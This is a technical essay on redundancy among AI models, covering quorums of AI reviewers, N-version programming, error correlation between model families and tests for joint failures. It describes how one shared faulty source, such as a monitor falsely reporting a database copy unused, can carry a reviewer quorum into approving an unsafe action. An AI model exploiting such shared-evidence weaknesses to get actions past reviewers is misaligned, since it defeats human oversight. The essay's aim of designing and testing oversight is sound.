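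deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose running 3f + 1 AI modules to tolerate f faulty ones. They recommend that the modules differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware and training data, and ideally come from several vendors. Their precedent is the Space Shuttle, whose four main computers ran identical software. A bug could have affected all four, so a fifth computer carried a backup program that other people had written.

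In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, a self-driving car has five decision modules. Four recognise a plastic bag on the road, one mistakes it for a person, and the car drives on. If the object were a person and four modules shared a flaw that made them mistake it for a bag, the car would also drive on. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold if a flaw affects more than f modules. Purchase records could show that the vendors and hardware differ, but not that the modules fail on different inputs. How to guarantee that is, in their words, "an open research question".

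He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose a requirement about the evidence reviewers read. Suppose an action needs approval from three of five reviewers, and three of them read the same outdated data feed. That one fault could produce enough approvals. He and Yu count the fewest upstream faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve an action, which is one in this example. A system operator sets a minimum for this count, say two. A program then traces what each reviewer read, treats unknown links as shared, and blocks any approved action whose count is below the minimum.

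Adding more reviewers while still requiring three approvals cannot raise the number, because the three who read the faulty feed can still approve the action by themselves. To raise it, the operator has to replace some of those three, give them other sources or change the voting rule. The number also depends on how far back the program traces the reviewers' sources. Two reviewers who use different data services seem separate if the program stops before the database that both services read.

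In a simulation by He and Yu that required two approvals out of three, three different models reading the same faulty source approved 96.8% of unsafe actions. Three copies of one model approved 6.7% when each had a separate source and only one source was faulty. But He and Yu programmed the simulated reviewers to fail with fixed probabilities when their evidence was faulty, and they left flaws in the shared model out of this comparison. The simulation therefore illustrates the argument but doesn't test it on real models.

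They also specify 120 tasks for such a test. In one, reviewers decide whether to approve deleting a copy of a database. A faulty monitor reports that nobody is using the copy, but the network traffic and the database's own status show that people are. The test gives reviewers either the same report or separate ones and counts how often they approve an unsafe action.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

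In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a system runs all the versions and votes on their outputs. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its best-known advocate, conjectured that programmers working independently would seldom make errors that coincided.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program then had to pass 200 tests, which differed from program to program so that this step would not remove the faults they shared. Knight and Leveson ran all the programs on one million inputs that resembled real use.

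Individually, the programs failed on only about 700 inputs per million on average, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives the average failure rate for a vote among three versions as about 40 per million, a seventeenth of the rate for one version. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been about 1.5 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a system more than 20 times as reliable as the real one.

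Avizienis and several former students blamed the result on casual development methods and inadequate testing. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had since tested 20 programs from four universities. They said these programs were written with methods close to those the critics favoured, and that the group had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

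The critics also pointed out that identical faults were rare in their own experiment. Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can cause failures on the same input, and that many of the faults they found were in unrelated parts of the programs. Whether the wrong outputs differ doesn't matter for a system that must always produce a correct output, since it fails whenever most of its programs fail. But it helps a system that can decline to answer, because then no wrong answer wins the vote.

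In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The agents wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three programming languages. Shape of Code describes the results.

| Programs | Inputs on which two or more failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, students, Pascal | 1,255 | 127 |
| 2026, agents, Pascal | 426 | 6 |
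| 2026, agents, Python | 424 | 57 |
| 2026, agents, Rust | 424 | 6 |

The agents' programs had fewer joint failures than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they had about 70 times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. The nearly equal counts in three languages suggest that the same inputs caused failures regardless of the language.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

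Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that contact between programmers is not needed to explain such results. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. If we choose two programmers independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

probability that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

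If the models failed independently, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if practically every input is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than under independence.

Suppose 10% of inputs are difficult, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on each difficult input and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 2.5%, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent, and the correlation ρ between their failures is 0.47. Having the programmers work separately would not change these numbers, because the correlation comes from the difficulty of the inputs.

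A second group of programmers who find different inputs hard would help. If the two programs come from groups with difficulty functions θ₁ and θ₂, the variance in the formula is replaced by the covariance of θ₁ and θ₂, which can be zero or negative. In the example, if the second group has trouble only with a different 10% of inputs, the two programs never fail together. Requiring different model families is useful to the extent that the families find different questions hard, which an operator can measure.

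### Different samples, prompts and models

Patel and colleagues report that varying the temperature lowered ρ between runs of one model from 0.42 to 0.18. A lower ρ does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors. Suppose a model always fails on the same 5% of questions and is otherwise always right, so that ρ between two runs is 1. If a higher temperature makes each run also fail at random on 5% of the other questions, ρ falls to 0.49. But the two runs now fail together on 5.2% of questions instead of 5%, and each run is wrong almost twice as often.

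This kind of variation brought little benefit in other experiments. In tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 rarely changed a model's most common answer. Rewording the prompt barely affected ρ among Kohli's judges.

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, compared varying the sampling with using different models. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision estimated people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs, with 100 items of each kind. For the two weight tasks, each model made 15 guesses per photograph at each of five temperatures. The median of one guess per model at temperature 0 did about as well as the median of all the guesses, and required far fewer guesses.

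On average, the three-model median was more accurate than 68% of individual guesses. Part of this advantage comes from the measure itself. For prices, each model guessed once per photograph, so the median was one of the three guesses. The middle of three numbers is never the farthest from the truth, so it cannot rank below a typical guess even if all three models err in the same direction.

The size of the errors is better evidence. Averaged over the tasks, the three-model median had a lower relative error than any single model, while extra samples from one model helped only marginally. For one photograph, two models underestimated the person's weight and the third overestimated it, so the errors partly cancelled. Talebirad and colleagues assume that errors are only weakly correlated across models but do not measure the correlation. In another study, 15 small models estimated quantities and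 their average errors correlated at 0.83, so much less of the error would cancel when their answers are combined.

When the models also received the product's title, the median's average error on prices fell from 88% to 45% of the true price. Giving them a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference. All three models received the same title, so the experiment does not test whether giving each model different evidence would reduce the error more.

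### Training a model to spread its errors

A developer can also train a model to scatter its mistakes over many wrong answers instead of concentrating them on one. A vote can then return the right answer even though single samples are no more accurate than before.

*D-FUSEr* (2026) describes a training reward based on this idea, which encourages a model to vary its mistakes. The paper proves that a model with a higher reward has a higher expected accuracy under majority voting. It also introduces anti-votes, in which the model gives its answer and the mistake it expects to be most common, and the vote gives that mistake less weight. In tests with three model families and four benchmarks, both techniques improved majority voting without making single answers less accurate.

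Neither technique fully solves the problem of shared errors. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong votes cannot be spread over several. An anti-vote works only if the model can identify the tempting answer as wrong, and a model that assigns high probability to a misconception would likely vote for it instead. The method also spreads errors across samples from one model, whereas a mixed panel needs errors to differ between models from different companies.

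### Different families, and the figure of 0.08

On mixed tests, Chen measured an error correlation (ρ) of 0.46 between models from different families and 0.53 between models from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues measured 0.26 between families and 0.36 within them. Patel and colleagues report only about 0.08 between the families in their Six Sigma Agent, and a correlation that low would make requiring models to come from different families far more valuable.

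Their tasks may explain some of the difference. If the system's small steps are about equally hard, the Eckhardt–Lee variance is low. Benchmarks usually mix easy and hard questions, which raises ρ. The system's three models are also all small, and Kim and colleagues found that less accurate models agree less often on wrong answers.

The low error rate also lowers ρ. Li and Hai found a latent correlation of about 0.6 between families. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong on 20% of questions have a ρ of about 0.37, while two that are each wrong on 5% have a ρ of about 0.27. The 5% error rate in the Six Sigma Agent therefore explains part of the gap, but would still leave ρ well above 0.08.

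Chance could explain much of the rest. If two models are each wrong on 5% of 1,000 steps, a ρ of 0.08 corresponds to about six joint errors and a ρ of 0.26 to about 15. On 200 steps, the same values correspond to about one joint error and three. Patel and colleagues do not give the number of steps behind their figure, so it is weak evidence even for their own tasks, and a designer with different tasks should not assume it applies.

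### When a more diverse model is less accurate

Requiring models from different families can force an operator to accept a weaker model. The formula for false agreement shows how this affects the rate of false agreement. Suppose an operator has one model that accepts 20% of false claims and is choosing a second. The values of ρ are the ones Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across families.

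| Second model | Its error rate | ρ | Both accept a false claim | First model's errors exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Different family, weaker | 30% | 0.26 | 10.8% | 46% |
| Same family, stronger | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% | 59% |

Replacing a model with an equally accurate one from another family reduces false agreement by 1.6 percentage points. The gain disappears once the new model's error rate reaches about 26%, and at 30% the operator would do better to stay within the family. Switching to a model from the same family with a 15% error rate would help as much as switching families without changing accuracy.

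In Gorbett and colleagues' measurements, the benefit of using different families was smaller still. With one kind of probe, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another kind, ρ also fell, from 0.42 within families to 0.35 across them, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an operator's choice of pair matters far more than whether the two models belong to the same family.

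### Mixing models of similar quality

Supporters of mixed panels can reply that these losses come from adding weak models, and that diversity should help when the models are about equally good. Mixed panels are usually compared with several samples from the best available model. When a further model combines those samples, the method is called Self-MoA, after mixture-of-agents. According to Chen, earlier work found that Self-MoA often beats a mixture of different models, and that mixing helps only when the models are similarly good.

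Chen's results fit this explanation. The groups of three whose votes did worse than their best member contained both strong and weak models. Chen then chose six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% and compared votes among them with votes among samples from the single best model. ρ was 0.42 between the different models and 0.80 between samples of the best one. Three votes are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes when they come from different models and 1.15 when they all come from the best one.

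With three votes on each side, the mixed panel was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random divisions of the data, and the mixed panel was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. The result therefore doesn't depend on one particular division, but it may not hold for other models, because every division reused the same models and questions.

On MATH-500, where ρ between the different models was 0.59, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Chen also compared many smaller groups of similarly accurate models. Groups with a lower ρ tended to gain more from voting, but the trend was not statistically significant once Chen accounted for the same models appearing in many groups.

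The reply is therefore probably right, but the gain is a few points, and "similar quality" has to mean similar quality on the task at hand. Two models with equal scores on a general benchmark may perform very differently on contracts or medical records.

### Measuring joint failures

The evidence favours a requirement about results over one about the models' origins. An operator could test compliance as follows:

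1. Draw a random sample of questions from the actual task and establish the right answers without using the models.
2. Run the whole panel, including the aggregation rule, on the sample.
3. Count the questions on which the rule returns a wrong answer, and those on which every instance is wrong.
4. Compare the error rate with that of the best single model and that of the same number of samples from it.

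The requirement would be a limit on the errors in step 3 and an improvement in step 4. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and would satisfy almost any rule about the number of vendors, but on MNLI their majority vote barely beat the best single judge.

A limit on ρ would be a poor substitute because an operator could meet it by adding random errors, whereas the count in step 3 would show that the panel had become worse. The all-wrong count also shows whether a more complex selection rule could gain enough to be worth building.

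A moderate limit can be tested with a few hundred questions. Showing with 95% confidence that the panel is wrong on fewer than 2% of questions takes about 150 questions if the panel makes no errors, or about 525 if it makes five. The operator would have to repeat the test whenever a developer updates one of the models, since the new version may fail on different questions. Keeping the questions secret would prevent anyone from tuning the models to them.

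An ordinary sample may contain no faulty sources, so the operator can test a requirement for separate evidence by introducing faults deliberately. He and Yu do this in 120 tasks, replacing one source with a false report and counting how often the panel approves an unsafe action. This shows whether the other reviewers reject the action, while tracing sources in the logs shows only which reviewers a fault could reach.

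Testing cannot establish very low rates of joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently at the reliability levels life-critical software needs. Suppose two models are each wrong once in 1,000 questions. If their errors are independent, they fail together once in a million. Confirming that rate would require checking about three million questions and finding no joint failure. Multiplying the two error rates avoids this test but assumes independence, and a correlation ρ of 0.01 between the errors would make joint failures 11 times as common.
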